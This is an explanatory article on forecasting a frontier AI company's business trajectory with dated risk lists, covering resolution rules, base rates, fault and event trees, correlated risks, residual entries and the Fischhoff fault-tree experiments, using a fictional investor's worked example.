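# Forecasting the future of a frontier AI company with lists of risks and probabilities

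## What a risk list for one company is and where the method comes from

A risk list is a list of distinct events that could change a company's course within a stated period, each with a probability. People use such lists to forecast the trajectory of a frontier AI company, meaning how its revenue, ownership, leadership, legal position and technical standing will change over that period. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Here is a short list for an unnamed company. The events are typical of such lists, and the probabilities are made up for illustration.

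| Event | Horizon | Resolution rule | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive leaves | End of 2027 | The company announces that someone else holds the post, even as a stand-in | 12% | Fundraising slips; senior staff may follow |
| A court halts sales of the main model | End of 2027 | A court order stops US sales for 30 days or more | 4% | Most revenue stops while the order stands |
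| The company raises money at a lower valuation | End of 2027 | A new funding round values the company below the previous round | 15% | Staff shares lose value; a takeover becomes likelier |
| The largest cloud supplier ends its contract | End of 2027 | Either party confirms the termination in public | 6% | Less computing power for training new models |
| Something important that is not on this list | End of 2027 | Two of three judges, named in advance, agree that an unlisted event moved annual revenue by a quarter or more | 20% | Unknown |

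Each row is an entry. The horizon is the period within which the event must happen to count, and the resolution rule is the written test that decides whether it did. Without a rule, two people can read the same news and disagree about, for example, whether a chief executive who becomes executive chair has left. The consequence column distinguishes likely events that would do little harm from unlikely ones that would do a lot. The last row is the residual entry. Leaving it out implies, usually unintentionally, that the other rows cover everything important that could happen.

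What an entry's probability measures depends on the rule for deciding whether the event happened. In March 2026, the price of *Sam Altman will step aside as CEO of OpenAI* on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, implied a 13% chance by the end of the year. The event came from a list of ten AI predictions by the Forbes writer Rob Toews, and the page's creator promised to follow whatever verdict Toews later published, even if other people disagreed with it. So the 13% was the chance that Toews would declare the prediction correct, which is close to, but not the same as, the chance that Altman would step aside.

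### What the probabilities mean

Some probabilities are frequencies, such as a US resident's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack, which is about 1 in 3.5 million based on a count of deaths between 1970 and 2007 (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019, *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*). The table's 12% chance that this company loses its chief executive in 2027 is a degree of belief. It is how strongly the list's maker expects the event, given the available evidence, because a one-off event has no frequency to count. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether probabilities mean anything for such events, and Mellers and colleagues name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics.

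Base rates and calibration connect degrees of belief to real events. A base rate is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 60 of 500 large technology companies changed their chief executive in an average year, the base rate would be 12%, and a forecaster who wrote 40% would need to justify it. People can disagree about which reference class to use, because every event is unique if described in enough detail. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% probability should happen.

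Events on a list can exclude one another or overlap. "Another company buys it", "it closes" and "it stays independent all year" are mutually exclusive. If they also cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100%. The entries in the table overlap, because a chief executive can leave in the same year that the valuation falls, and one event may well cause the other. The probabilities of overlapping events have no fixed total. On Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, a long list of events with a separate probability for each, bettors in June 2026 gave 94% to Anthropic selling shares to the public for the first time, 95% to Dario Amodei remaining its chief executive all year and 89% to some leading AI lab reaching a valuation of a trillion dollars. Those add up to 278%, which is possible because all three can happen in the same year.

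### Scenarios, registers and fault trees

People confuse risk lists with three older tools that resemble them. The least similar in spirit is the narrative scenario, a small set of coherent stories about how the future might go. The oil company Shell made the method famous in business, and *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Shell came to use it. Shell had previously relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Its planning team, led by Pierre Wack, knew the work of the American strategist Herman Kahn. Shell tried scenarios as an experiment in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973.

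Wack's account is a warning to people who make risk lists. An early exercise in France combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, to get four futures. Managers could not use them. A later set of four global scenarios, each internally consistent, met the same response, which Wack sums up as "So what!" Separating the uncertain from the predetermined did help. By predetermined, Wack means events that have already occurred but whose effects have yet to arrive. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, a planner downstream knows the effects will reach Benares within days and doesn't need to estimate a probability. An AI company's signed contracts for data centres are similar, and a list of possible shocks leaves them out.

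Planning in the Shell style "has never really been about predicting the future," according to Harvard Business Review (2013). The introduction to Wack's article credits the method with preparing Shell's managers for the oil crisis of 1973, though not for its timing. A risk list is also judged on timing, so an entry for an oil crisis by the end of 1972 would have counted as a miss, however well the planners understood the oil market.

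*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five year-by-year scenarios about AI, each with more than one ending. In "The Plateau", progress slows, and early in 2027 a fictional market leader called FrontierAI stakes its strategy on one last giant training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI share prices plunge. In the other, the run works, rivals poach the company's researchers, and the secrets spread. A risk list would reduce this story to one row, "the next training run disappoints", with a percentage beside it. The row would give readers a number that events can prove wrong, but it would leave out what follows.

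The think tank's method shows how similar the two forms can be. The team at the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors, cut them to nine and treated each as a yes-or-no state of the world, which makes 512 combinations. It discarded the implausible and irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It considered attaching likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously. For anyone borrowing the method, the cut from 25 factors to nine matters more. The team wanted factors that were as independent of each other as possible, so it set aside those that act through others, such as a global economic crisis and a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan. That is reasonable for building distinct stories, but on a company's risk list the same events are common causes, which make several entries more likely at once.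 Leaving them out would discard some of the most important information.

The risk register that companies and government agencies keep is closer to the risk list. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, sets out a template in which each row describes a risk and gives its likelihood, impact, planned response, response cost, owner and current status. Managers rank risks by exposure, which is likelihood times impact, so a 15% chance of losing $2 billion comes before a 4% chance of losing $5 billion. A register is meant to ensure that someone acts on each risk. An outsider's risk list has no owner or response column because an outsider can't act on risks such as OpenAI's lawsuits and can only decide how to deal with the company.

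The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a public register of 95 risks, sorted into five bands of likelihood from under 0.2% to over 25%. The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because those threats change faster. It analyzes slow, "chronic" problems such as antimicrobial resistance separately, because they are not events with a date. A frontier AI company also has chronic problems, such as prices that fall a little every month because of competition from cheap models. This decline can do more harm than a lawsuit, but a resolution rule written for sudden events will never count it.

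The British register is also deliberately incomplete. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for an earlier edition, says that the underlying assessment "does not aim to capture every risk" but seeks a representative range. That is enough for emergency planners because they prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as power cuts, for which they can stockpile generators.

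An engineer's fault tree works backwards from one undesired outcome, called the top event, to the combinations of faults that would produce it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur, and an OR gate joins faults when any one is enough. If the top event were "the company runs out of cash in 2027", an AND gate would join "spending exceeds revenue" to "investors refuse new money", since neither would cause it alone. A flat list puts the two on separate rows and doesn't show that both are needed. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* traces the technique to Bell Telephone Laboratories, which devised it in 1961 to check the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

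*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that someone early in the Apollo programme calculated the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, and got an unacceptably low figure. In response, NASA gave up most numerical risk analysis until the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry took up such methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The handbook notes that the faults in a tree "are not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst judges realistic.

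The *Fault Tree Handbook*, issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1981, uses a small calculation to show how ignoring failures outside an analysis can make a system look too safe. Take a system whose known failures have a probability of about one in a thousand, and add an independent backup. Both must now fail, so the computed risk drops to one in a million. But suppose failures outside the analysis have a probability of one in ten thousand. These were a small part of the total risk before the backup was added, but now they make up nearly all of it, and the analyst believes the system is a hundred times safer than it is. The handbook concludes that a very low number means the system will fail "in a way not considered." Similarly, the better a company's managers deal with the listed risks, the larger the share of the remaining risk that belongs to the residual entry for unlisted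 risks.

The risk list is a simplified mixture of these tools. Its rows and its weighing of likelihood against impact come from the register. The habit of asking what would have to happen for a given outcome comes from the fault tree, and the attention to events outside the company comes from scenario planning. Its numbers, deadlines and rules come mostly from forecasting tournaments, contests in which people attach probabilities to events and organisers score them afterwards. The research arm of the US intelligence community ran four large ones between 2011 and 2015. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why the forecasts needed numbers. "Might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, so a forecaster who uses the phrase can never be wrong. Forecasters in trouble also claim that the event almost happened, which a resolution rule guards against, or that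 it will happen eventually, which a horizon guards against.

Vague words can mislead even when nobody is using them to be evasive. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the odds of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion at roughly 30%. According to Mellers and colleagues, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he seems to have thought the odds were better than that.

### Who makes the lists, and for which decisions

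In July 2025, JPMorgan's analysts described OpenAI's lead in frontier models as an "increasingly fragile moat" and warned of growing risks from talent loss, litigation and the company's unusual structure (Fortune, 2025). To use such a warning to value the company, an investor needs to estimate both the probability of each loss and its size.

A firm that builds its product on one company's model has a narrower worry, which is whether the model will still be on sale next year at a price the firm can afford. It can ignore a fall in the company's valuation unless that leads to a shutdown. Like the emergency planner, the firm can live with an incomplete list of risks, because a contract with a second supplier helps whatever takes the first one offline. The investor cannot, because a shock moves the share price whether or not it was on the list.

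Employees who hold shares they cannot yet sell care most about the date of the company's stock market listing and the share price that day. A government department is deciding how much to rely on a supplier that might change owners or lose a court case. A court order with a 4% probability could therefore come first on one group's list and be missing from another's.

Commentators mostly want to make an argument, and their lists tend to be incomplete. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) opens with a deflating or bursting AI bubble and calls a crash "if not guaranteed, then highly likely". The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, offered a list of all the reasons why OpenAI could fail. Such a list leaves out good surprises, as do the four named events in the table above. NIST cites a government rule that US federal agencies' risk profiles must cover opportunities as well as threats.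 The rule suits a frontier AI company because a technical breakthrough could change its trajectory as much as a lawsuit could.

### Why one company is harder to forecast than an industry

Suppose ten AI companies each have a 12% chance of losing their chief executive next year, independently of one another. A forecaster who predicts two departures or fewer will be right about nine times in ten. A forecaster looking at a single company can't narrow the outcome in this way, because its chief executive either leaves or stays. Many shocks also cancel out across an industry. When a large customer moves from one AI company to another, the industry's total revenue hardly changes, but the trajectories of both companies do.

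Single decisions also matter more. A few directors can dismiss a chief executive, and a few executives decide whether to bet on a training run. Sometimes the people deciding are outside the company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed an export-control order on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and the model returned to customers worldwide the next day. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tracked the order's effect on one dated forecast. The order barely moved the central estimate, a stock market listing around the end of the year, but it made very bad outcomes more likely until the department withdrew it. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's middle date of 15 December.

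That shock came and went within a month, and the field moves at a similar pace. The Centre for Future Generations found that even one or two months could substantially change the trajectories it was projecting. It also judged that the speed of AI development limits the use of historical analogies, which makes base rates less reliable. Only a handful of frontier AI companies exist, all young or recently transformed. A forecaster who widens the reference class to "large technology companies" gets more cases, but they are less similar to the company being forecast.

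Forecasting can still work when the reference class is small. Volunteers in the intelligence tournaments gave probabilities for leadership changes and international negotiations that had no close precedent, and Mellers and colleagues call the accuracy of their pooled forecasts surprising. But the organisers wrote the questions, so the volunteers only had to judge how likely the events in them were, and nobody scored them on events that no question mentioned.

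## Building a list and combining its probabilities

Anyone forecasting a single company has to write the questions before answering them. Engineers who assess reactors and rockets have the same task, and much of the method comes from them. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the task to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They defined risk as the full table of answers, in which each row holds a scenario, its probability and a measure of damage.

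In this section's example, an investor holds shares in a fictional frontier AI company and wants to know what could reduce the shares' value in 2027. All the numbers are also made up, and the example uses the same five entries throughout.

### Finding the entries

The forecaster first chooses the outcome and the time horizon, because they determine which risks belong on the list. This investor cares about any event that would reduce the company's value by at least 5% during 2027.

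An analyst can find candidate risks by working backwards from the outcome, as in a fault tree. For example, the company's value falls if investors expect less revenue, which happens if customers leave or sales stop. Customers leave if a rival's model is better or if a security breach destroys their trust, and sales stop if a government orders it. The analyst stops at events that an outsider could observe and date.

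In a premortem, a team imagines that the company has already failed, and each member explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, recommends the method because people often keep their doubts to themselves during planning. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter on the method, the 1989 experiment behind that figure found only that people produced about 30% more reasons. Some of the extra reasons may be bad, but they are easy to delete at this stage.

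Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that people doing premortems blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. Employees imagining the failure of their own company may therefore list regulators and rivals but omit overspending. A second round that excludes outside causes might recover some of the omitted ones.

The analyst can also go through what the company depends on, item by item: chips, electricity, cash, researchers, customers, permission to sell. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) describes two industrial versions of this. Failure mode and effects analysis takes each component in turn and records how it could fail and what would follow. A hazard and operability study, still common in the chemical industry, pairs guide words such as "no", "insufficient" and "incorrect" with quantities such as coolant. Replacing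 coolant with chips gives "no chips", "insufficient chips" and "incorrect chips". "Incorrect chips" could mean a design flaw in a new generation of chips, which could delay every training run planned on them.

These searches produce duplicates. "Investors refuse new money", "the company can't pay for its data centres" and "emergency fundraising" are all stages of one funding shortfall. Kaplan and Garrick point out that each row is a category, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and they want categories that don't overlap. Broad categories keep the list short but make the damage column vaguer. "Hostile government action" could mean a month-long sales ban or a forced break-up, so the loss listed beside it has to be an average.

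After merging, the investor has five entries and writes a resolution rule for each.

| Entry | It counts if, during 2027... | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of technical lead | a named index ranks a rival's model first throughout December | 25% |
| Serious security incident | the company or a regulator confirms the theft of a model or of customer data | 20% |
| Hostile government action | an official order stops or restricts sales of a main model for 30 days or more | 15% |
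| Change of chief executive | the company announces that someone else holds the post | 8% |
| Funding shortfall | the company misses a debt payment or raises money at under half its last valuation | 5% |

Writing the rules often changes the entries. "Loss of technical lead" seemed clear until the investor had to choose an index, and a different index might justify a different probability.

### Setting each number

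Analysts usually start with a base rate. If the company has little history of its own, they can use data from comparable cases. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls this surrogate data and gives the example of the first nuclear power stations, whose designers relied on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.

Suppose similar companies have had five serious security incidents in 22 company-years, and this company has had none in its three years. Pooling the two records gives five in 25, or 20%, but it gives a year at this company the same weight as a year at any other. Kaplan and Garrick describe a fuller method based on Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The analyst starts with what is known about similar plants, including how much they differ from one another, and then updates on the record of the plant being assessed.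 That plant's own record should get more weight when the plants differ more.

When an entry has almost nothing to count, the investor can use a test based on Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability. They imagine a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. The investor compares a bet that wins a prize if the chief executive changes in 2027 with a bet that wins the same prize if a coupon drawn blindly is numbered 80 or lower. If the two bets seem equally good, the investor's probability of a change is 8%. The test makes clear what the investor means by 8%, though the estimate may still be badly wrong.

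### Moving between horizons

Evidence often covers a different period from the list. The investor's 15% for hostile government action is a one-year risk, but someone planning to hold the shares for three years needs the three-year risk. If the risk is the same each year, the company has an 85% chance of avoiding hostile action in each one. Its chance of avoiding it in all three is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61.4%, so the chance of at least one hostile action is 38.6%. Tripling 15% gives 45%, which is too high because it double-counts cases where hostile action occurs in two of the three years.

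A yearly risk *p* becomes 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over *n* years. The formula also works for parts of a year, so 15% a year is 7.8% over six months. Engineers usually write this with a continuous failure rate, λ. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the chance of failure by time *t* as 1 − e^(−λ*t*). A 15% yearly risk corresponds to a λ of about 0.163 per year.

All of this fails if the risk changes over time, as it usually does for new technology. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* examines 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 7% of all their launches failed, but 28% of the first few did. Fifteen of the systems flew at least five times, and 13 of those had a failure within their first five flights. If the risk had been a constant 7%, only four or five of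 the 15 would be expected to fail that early. A frontier AI company that has just started selling a new kind of product may be in a similar early period, in which case a long-run average would understate its risk.

Risks can also rise over time. Paté-Cornell reports that an analysis done after the 2011 tsunami at Fukushima, using Japanese earthquake records going back to the year 840, found that very large earthquakes had become more frequent. The analysis calculated the chance of an accident like Fukushima's with both a constant rate and a rising one. For a company, the most common problem is that many dangers are tied to particular dates. If a large debt falls due in 2028, most of the three-year risk of a funding shortfall belongs to that year, so it would be wrong to spread the risk evenly over the three years.

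### The chance that at least one event happens

The five probabilities add up to 73%. That isn't the chance of a bad year, because a year with two of the events in it counts twice towards the sum. If the events are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, the easiest route is to find the chance that nothing happens:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.446

The chance of at least one event is the remaining 55.4%. Jahanian explains how to correct the sum to get the same answer. The method first subtracts the chance of each pair of events happening together, about 20 points in total, from the 73% sum. This removes too much, because a year with three events contains three pairs, so the method adds back 2.5 points for the triples, and so on. The correction is small when the events are rare. If each of the five risks were a tenth as large, the sum would be 7.3% and the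 correct figure 7.1%.

If the events aren't independent, the chance that at least one happens in a year could be anywhere from 25% to 73%. It is 25% if the other four events happen only in years when the company loses its technical lead, and 73% if no two of the events happen in the same year. The five probabilities alone don't narrow that range, so a forecaster who reports 55.4% is also making a claim about how the events are related.

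If the risk of losing the lead could reasonably be anything from 15% to 35%, the combined probability also varies, from 49.5% to 61.4% if the risks are independent. The decimal places are useful for checking the arithmetic, but the evidence doesn't justify them.

### How causes join

To show how events are related, the analyst has to switch temporarily from a flat list to a tree. *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) distinguishes two types that people often confuse. A fault tree shows relationships among events, while an event tree shows a sequence and gives each branch a conditional probability, which is the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened.

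A small fault tree can show where the 5% for a funding shortfall comes from. An AND gate joins two conditions, that the company needs outside money in 2027 and that investors refuse to provide it. Suppose the first has a probability of 50%. Investors are more likely to refuse a company that is short of cash, so the probability that they refuse is 10% if the company needs the money, compared with 6% overall. The probability of a shortfall is therefore 50% × 10%, or 5%. Using the overall 6% instead would give only 3%, which is too low.

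Engineers use larger fault trees to find a system's weak points. They look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults that bring the whole system down. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer that can survive the loss of either of its two processors but stops if their shared power supply fails. An AI company that rents computing power from two cloud suppliers has the same weakness if both depend on the same chip maker. On a flat list, "first supplier fails" and "second supplier fails" would look like separate, survivable problems.

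### Causes that several entries share

For known common causes, Ruijters and Stoelinga recommend adding the cause to the fault tree as a separate event, joined by an OR gate to each fault it can produce. This works well for a manufacturing defect that disables both a component and its spare. But a stock market crash makes several of the investor's entries more likely without guaranteeing any of them, so an event tree that branches first on the crash is easier to use.

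Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crash in 2027. In a crash, investors have less money to invest, and politicians whose voters have lost savings may be quicker to act against AI companies. The investor therefore gives each of those two entries one probability for a year with a crash and another for a year without one, and leaves the other three entries unchanged. The table is based on the assumption that the events are independent of each other within each kind of year.

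| | Crash (20%) | No crash (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding shortfall | 17% | 2% | 5% |
| Hostile government action | 35% | 10% | 15% |
| Both of these | 5.95% | 0.2% | 1.35% |
| At least one of the five entries | 70.2% | 51.3% | 55.1% |
| Two or more of the five entries | 28.1% | 12.3% | 15.4% |

The overall column is a weighted average of the other two. For a funding shortfall, it is 20% of 17% plus 80% of 2%, which gives the original 5%. The entries on the list haven't changed, but the chance of a shortfall and government action in the same year is 1.35%, nearly twice the 0.75% that comes from multiplying 5% by 15%.

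According to Paté-Cornell, the probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Here, the chance of a funding shortfall is 5% and the chance of government action given a shortfall is 27%, so the chance of both is 1.35%. The 27% figure is that high because 68% of shortfalls happen in crash years.

Paté-Cornell warns that assuming independence can make failure look much less likely than it is, and gives the example of three storms that met off New England and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another. The warning is right for events that do harm in combination, but assuming independence slightly overstates the chance of at least one event, which is 55.1% with the crash in the model and 55.4% without it. This is because the crash gathers bad events into the same years and leaves other years quieter. Jahanian cites a proof of the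 same pattern in ordinary fault trees, where the independence formula gives an upper limit on the chance of failure when combinations of faults share components. An investor can therefore ignore the crash when estimating the chance that anything will go wrong, but not when estimating the chance that several things will go wrong at once.

Adding "market crash, 20%" as a sixth row would count the same damage twice whenever a crash led to a funding shortfall. Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, argues that outside events belong inside the main model, because the useful question is how much they contribute to the risk of the thing being studied.

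### Multiplying many steps

Event trees can lead forecasters to underestimate the probability of an outcome that requires several stages. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. When Trump had passed four of the six, Yudkowsky noted in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's estimates for the last two stages implied a 25% chance.

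Yudkowsky identifies three errors that tend to occur together. People multiply probabilities without adjusting each one for the earlier stages, even though a candidate who has won four stages is stronger than he seemed at the start. They overlook other possible routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities like 95%, so with enough stages they can make almost anything look impossible.

The investor could easily do this with the first entry on the list. To take the technical lead, a rival must train a better model, get enough chips, raise the money, keep its researchers, satisfy regulators and release the model on time. Multiplying six steps at 70% each gives 12%. But a rival that has already trained a better model has shown that it can get chips, money and people. If the first step stays at 70% and each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the result is 41%.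 That is far from the 25% on the list, so the investor should work out which assumption is wrong before using any of these figures.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the errors come from the numbers people put in, so Yudkowsky goes too far in recommending that people avoid this style of reasoning entirely. In the discussion under the post, several readers objected to the word "fallacy", and one passed on a report that the best forecasters in a large tournament project used the method all the time. A sensible precaution is to also estimate the outcome directly and investigate any large gap between the two answers.

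The same precaution helps with OR gates, where the error makes the combined probability too high. If the investor split hostile government action into ten rows, such as an export order, a competition case and a lost licence, and gave each a modest-looking 3%, the chance of at least one would be 26% instead of 15%.

### Sizing the residual entry

Kaplan and Garrick imagine a critic who says that any list of scenarios is incomplete, and that the scenarios nobody has thought of are the ones to worry about. They concede the point but add that the alternatives to building a reactor have unknown dangers too, so incompleteness alone can't settle whether to build one. Nor can it settle which of two AI companies an investor should choose. Kaplan and Garrick account for the missing scenarios by adding a residual entry to the list, which they call the "other" category.

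The investor needs to justify the probability they give the residual entry. Suppose they choose 10% and treat the entry as independent of the rest. The chance that none of the events happens then falls from 44.6% to 40.1%, so the chance of at least one rises from 55.4% to 59.9%.

Kaplan and Garrick would use Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability of the "other" category. Their evidence is that no scenario in that category has happened so far, since any that had would already be on the list. Suppose frontier AI companies have 20 company-years of experience between them. If the analyst starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 20 years without an event bring the estimate down to 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100%, gives 2.4%. The starting assumption matters this much because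 there are so few years of experience.

A bigger problem with this calculation is that the number of "other" events is always zero, because each surprise is added to the list as soon as it happens. It would be better to count the shocks that were missing from the list when they happened. If three of the 20 company-years contained one, the first starting assumption gives 4 in 22, or 18%. Getting that count requires keeping old lists and comparing them with what happened.

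Another approach is to borrow a ratio from fields with longer records. Benjamin and colleagues compared calculated risks with actual failures and concluded that, for complex new systems, the risk from unknown or underappreciated causes is typically about four times the known risk. Their guidelines set this ratio at zero for systems with at least 125 flights and a failure rate that has levelled off, and at up to nine for systems developed under extreme time pressure. In nuclear power, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was about right on the risks it listed, but its overall estimate was too low. It predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and by the end of 2012 the world had seen three accidents with core melts in about 15,000. Only the one at Fukushima came from a kind of risk that the study had covered. At Three Mile Island the control room's instruments were inadequate, and at Chernobyl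 the operators made errors of a kind that analysts did not yet model.

Four times 55.4% is more than 100%, so the ratio only makes sense for rare disasters. The only such event on the investor's list is the funding shortfall, at 5%. A ratio of four would put the chance of an equally destructive unlisted event at 20%, and the full range of ratios, from zero to nine, would put it between 0% and 45%. Even 20% is probably too high for a residual entry, because the ratio includes underappreciated risks as well as unknown ones. Engineers knew before the two Space Shuttle disasters that seals could fail in the cold and that loose foam could damage the craft, but they underestimated both risks. On a company's list, the way to correct that kind of error is to raise the probabilities of existing entries.

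Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that a residual entry can't solve the problem if its size is a probability, because nobody can know how much is missing. People also tend to give such an entry too little probability. In an example Derbyshire borrows, someone believes an urn holds only red and black balls, then draws a yellow one. She gave yellow no probability for Bayes' theorem to update, so she must start again with a new set of possibilities. A residual entry avoids this only if it is large enough. Otherwise, Derbyshire argues, each new scenario has to take its probability from the scenarios already listed, and policymakers may stop paying attention to a listed scenario that still matters.

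This last objection applies to lists whose entries exclude one another and must add up to 100%. The investor's entries can overlap, so adding one doesn't require lowering the others. If the investor learns in March of a 4% chance that chip supplies will be disrupted, they can add that entry and lower the residual entry from 10% to about 6%, which leaves the overall 59.9% unchanged. Or they could keep the residual at 10%, reasoning that one overlooked danger suggests there are more.

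Derbyshire's own proposal comes from the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who replaced probability with degrees of surprise. People rate how astonished they would be by each outcome, for example from 0 to 10. The ratings needn't add up to anything, so people can add new outcomes at any time without changing the existing ratings. But nobody can calculate an expected loss from the ratings or check their calibration, which is a serious drawback for an investor deciding how much of the company to own.

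Conversation alone can also change people's opinions about whether a list is complete. Jeff Kaufman, whose many-step estimate of the probability that cryonics would work was one of those Yudkowsky criticized, later removed most of the probability from his "other" category because discussions had made him more confident that his list was exhaustive. He may have been right, but a group whose members have read the same things will stop suggesting new entries even if the list is incomplete.

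No single size for the residual entry is defensible, so it helps to try several. With residual entries of 5%, 10% and 20%, the chance of at least one event is 57.7%, 59.9% and 64.3%. The choice hardly changes the general outlook for this investor, but it changes the chance of a disaster much more. If unlisted events were as destructive as a funding shortfall, a 20% residual entry would raise that chance from 5% to 24%.

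### Ranking the entries

A less likely event may deserve more attention than a likelier one if it would do much more damage. The investor estimates how much of the company's value each event would destroy, and multiplies this by the event's probability to get the expected loss.

| Entry | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Rank by probability | Rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
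| Loss of technical lead | 25% | 30% | 7.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Serious security incident | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 2 | 5 |
| Hostile government action | 15% | 15% | 2.25% | 3 | 3 |
| Change of chief executive | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 4 | 4 |
| Funding shortfall | 5% | 70% | 3.5% | 5 | 2 |

The funding shortfall rises from last place to second, and the security incident falls from second place to last. The residual entry can't be ranked until the investor guesses a loss for it. A guess of 30% would make its expected loss 3% and put it third.

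The discussion should also cover the crash, although it has no row in the list. Government action and a funding shortfall together have an expected loss of 2.9% in a year without a crash and 17.15% in a year with one. At a 20% probability, the crash accounts for 2.85 percentage points of the 5.75 that these two entries contribute on average. The rows alone don't show that about half of this loss comes from the crash, or that a bet against the stock market might offset part of it.

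Kaplan and Garrick, who helped develop these methods, criticize expected loss. They find the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a likely nuisance with an unlikely catastrophe. A 1% chance of losing everything has an expected loss of 1%, the same as the security incident, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a risk curve, which gives the probability of losing at least a certain amount. If the listed events are independent, the investor faces a 55.4% chance that at least one of them will by itself destroy at least 5% of the company's value. The chance is 44.3% for a loss of at least 15%, 28.8% for at least 30%, and 5% for at least 70%.

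Which part of the curve matters depends on the reader. Paté-Cornell notes that an average is a poor guide for risk-averse people who care most about the extremes. An investor who has borrowed heavily and couldn't survive a 60% loss should put the funding shortfall first, while a pension fund with a tiny holding can rank the risks by expected loss.

### Dating the list and revising it

A list needs a date because its probabilities depend on what its maker knew at the time and how much of the forecast period remained. If no hostile government action has occurred by the end of June 2027, its 15% probability should fall to about 7.8% for the rest of the year, assuming a constant risk. Leaving it at 15% would nearly double the forecast for those six months without any new evidence.

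When an event on the list happens, the probabilities of the other events change as well. If the company has a funding shortfall in February and the investor doesn't yet know whether a wider crash caused it, the full-year probability of government action rises from 15% to 27%. If share prices are visibly collapsing, it rises to 35%. If they clearly aren't, it falls to 10% despite the shortfall. The investor should save a dated copy of each version of the list, since the old versions are the only record of which shocks were left off.

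## Experiments on how a list changes the judgments made from it

People can find the gaps in an old copy of a list by looking for events that happened but weren't on it. They have to notice gaps in the current copy without that help, and experiments since the 1970s show that people are bad at this. How a list divides up the possibilities also changes the probabilities people give, even when the possibilities stay the same.

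### A fault tree with missing branches

In the best-known experiment, from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012), psychologists showed people a diagram of possible reasons why a car will not start. One group saw the full diagram, which had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw pruned versions, each missing three of the named branches.

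Everyone had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and divide the delays among the branches. The instructions said that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities" and that the last branch was for the rest.

People who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that the 93 students with the full tree attributed an average of 7.8% of failures to other problems, and 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief together. The 29 students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% of failures to other problems, but their average was 14%.

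| Who judged, and what was missing | Share given to other problems | Share if they had noticed every gap | Share if they had noticed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| 26 students; battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
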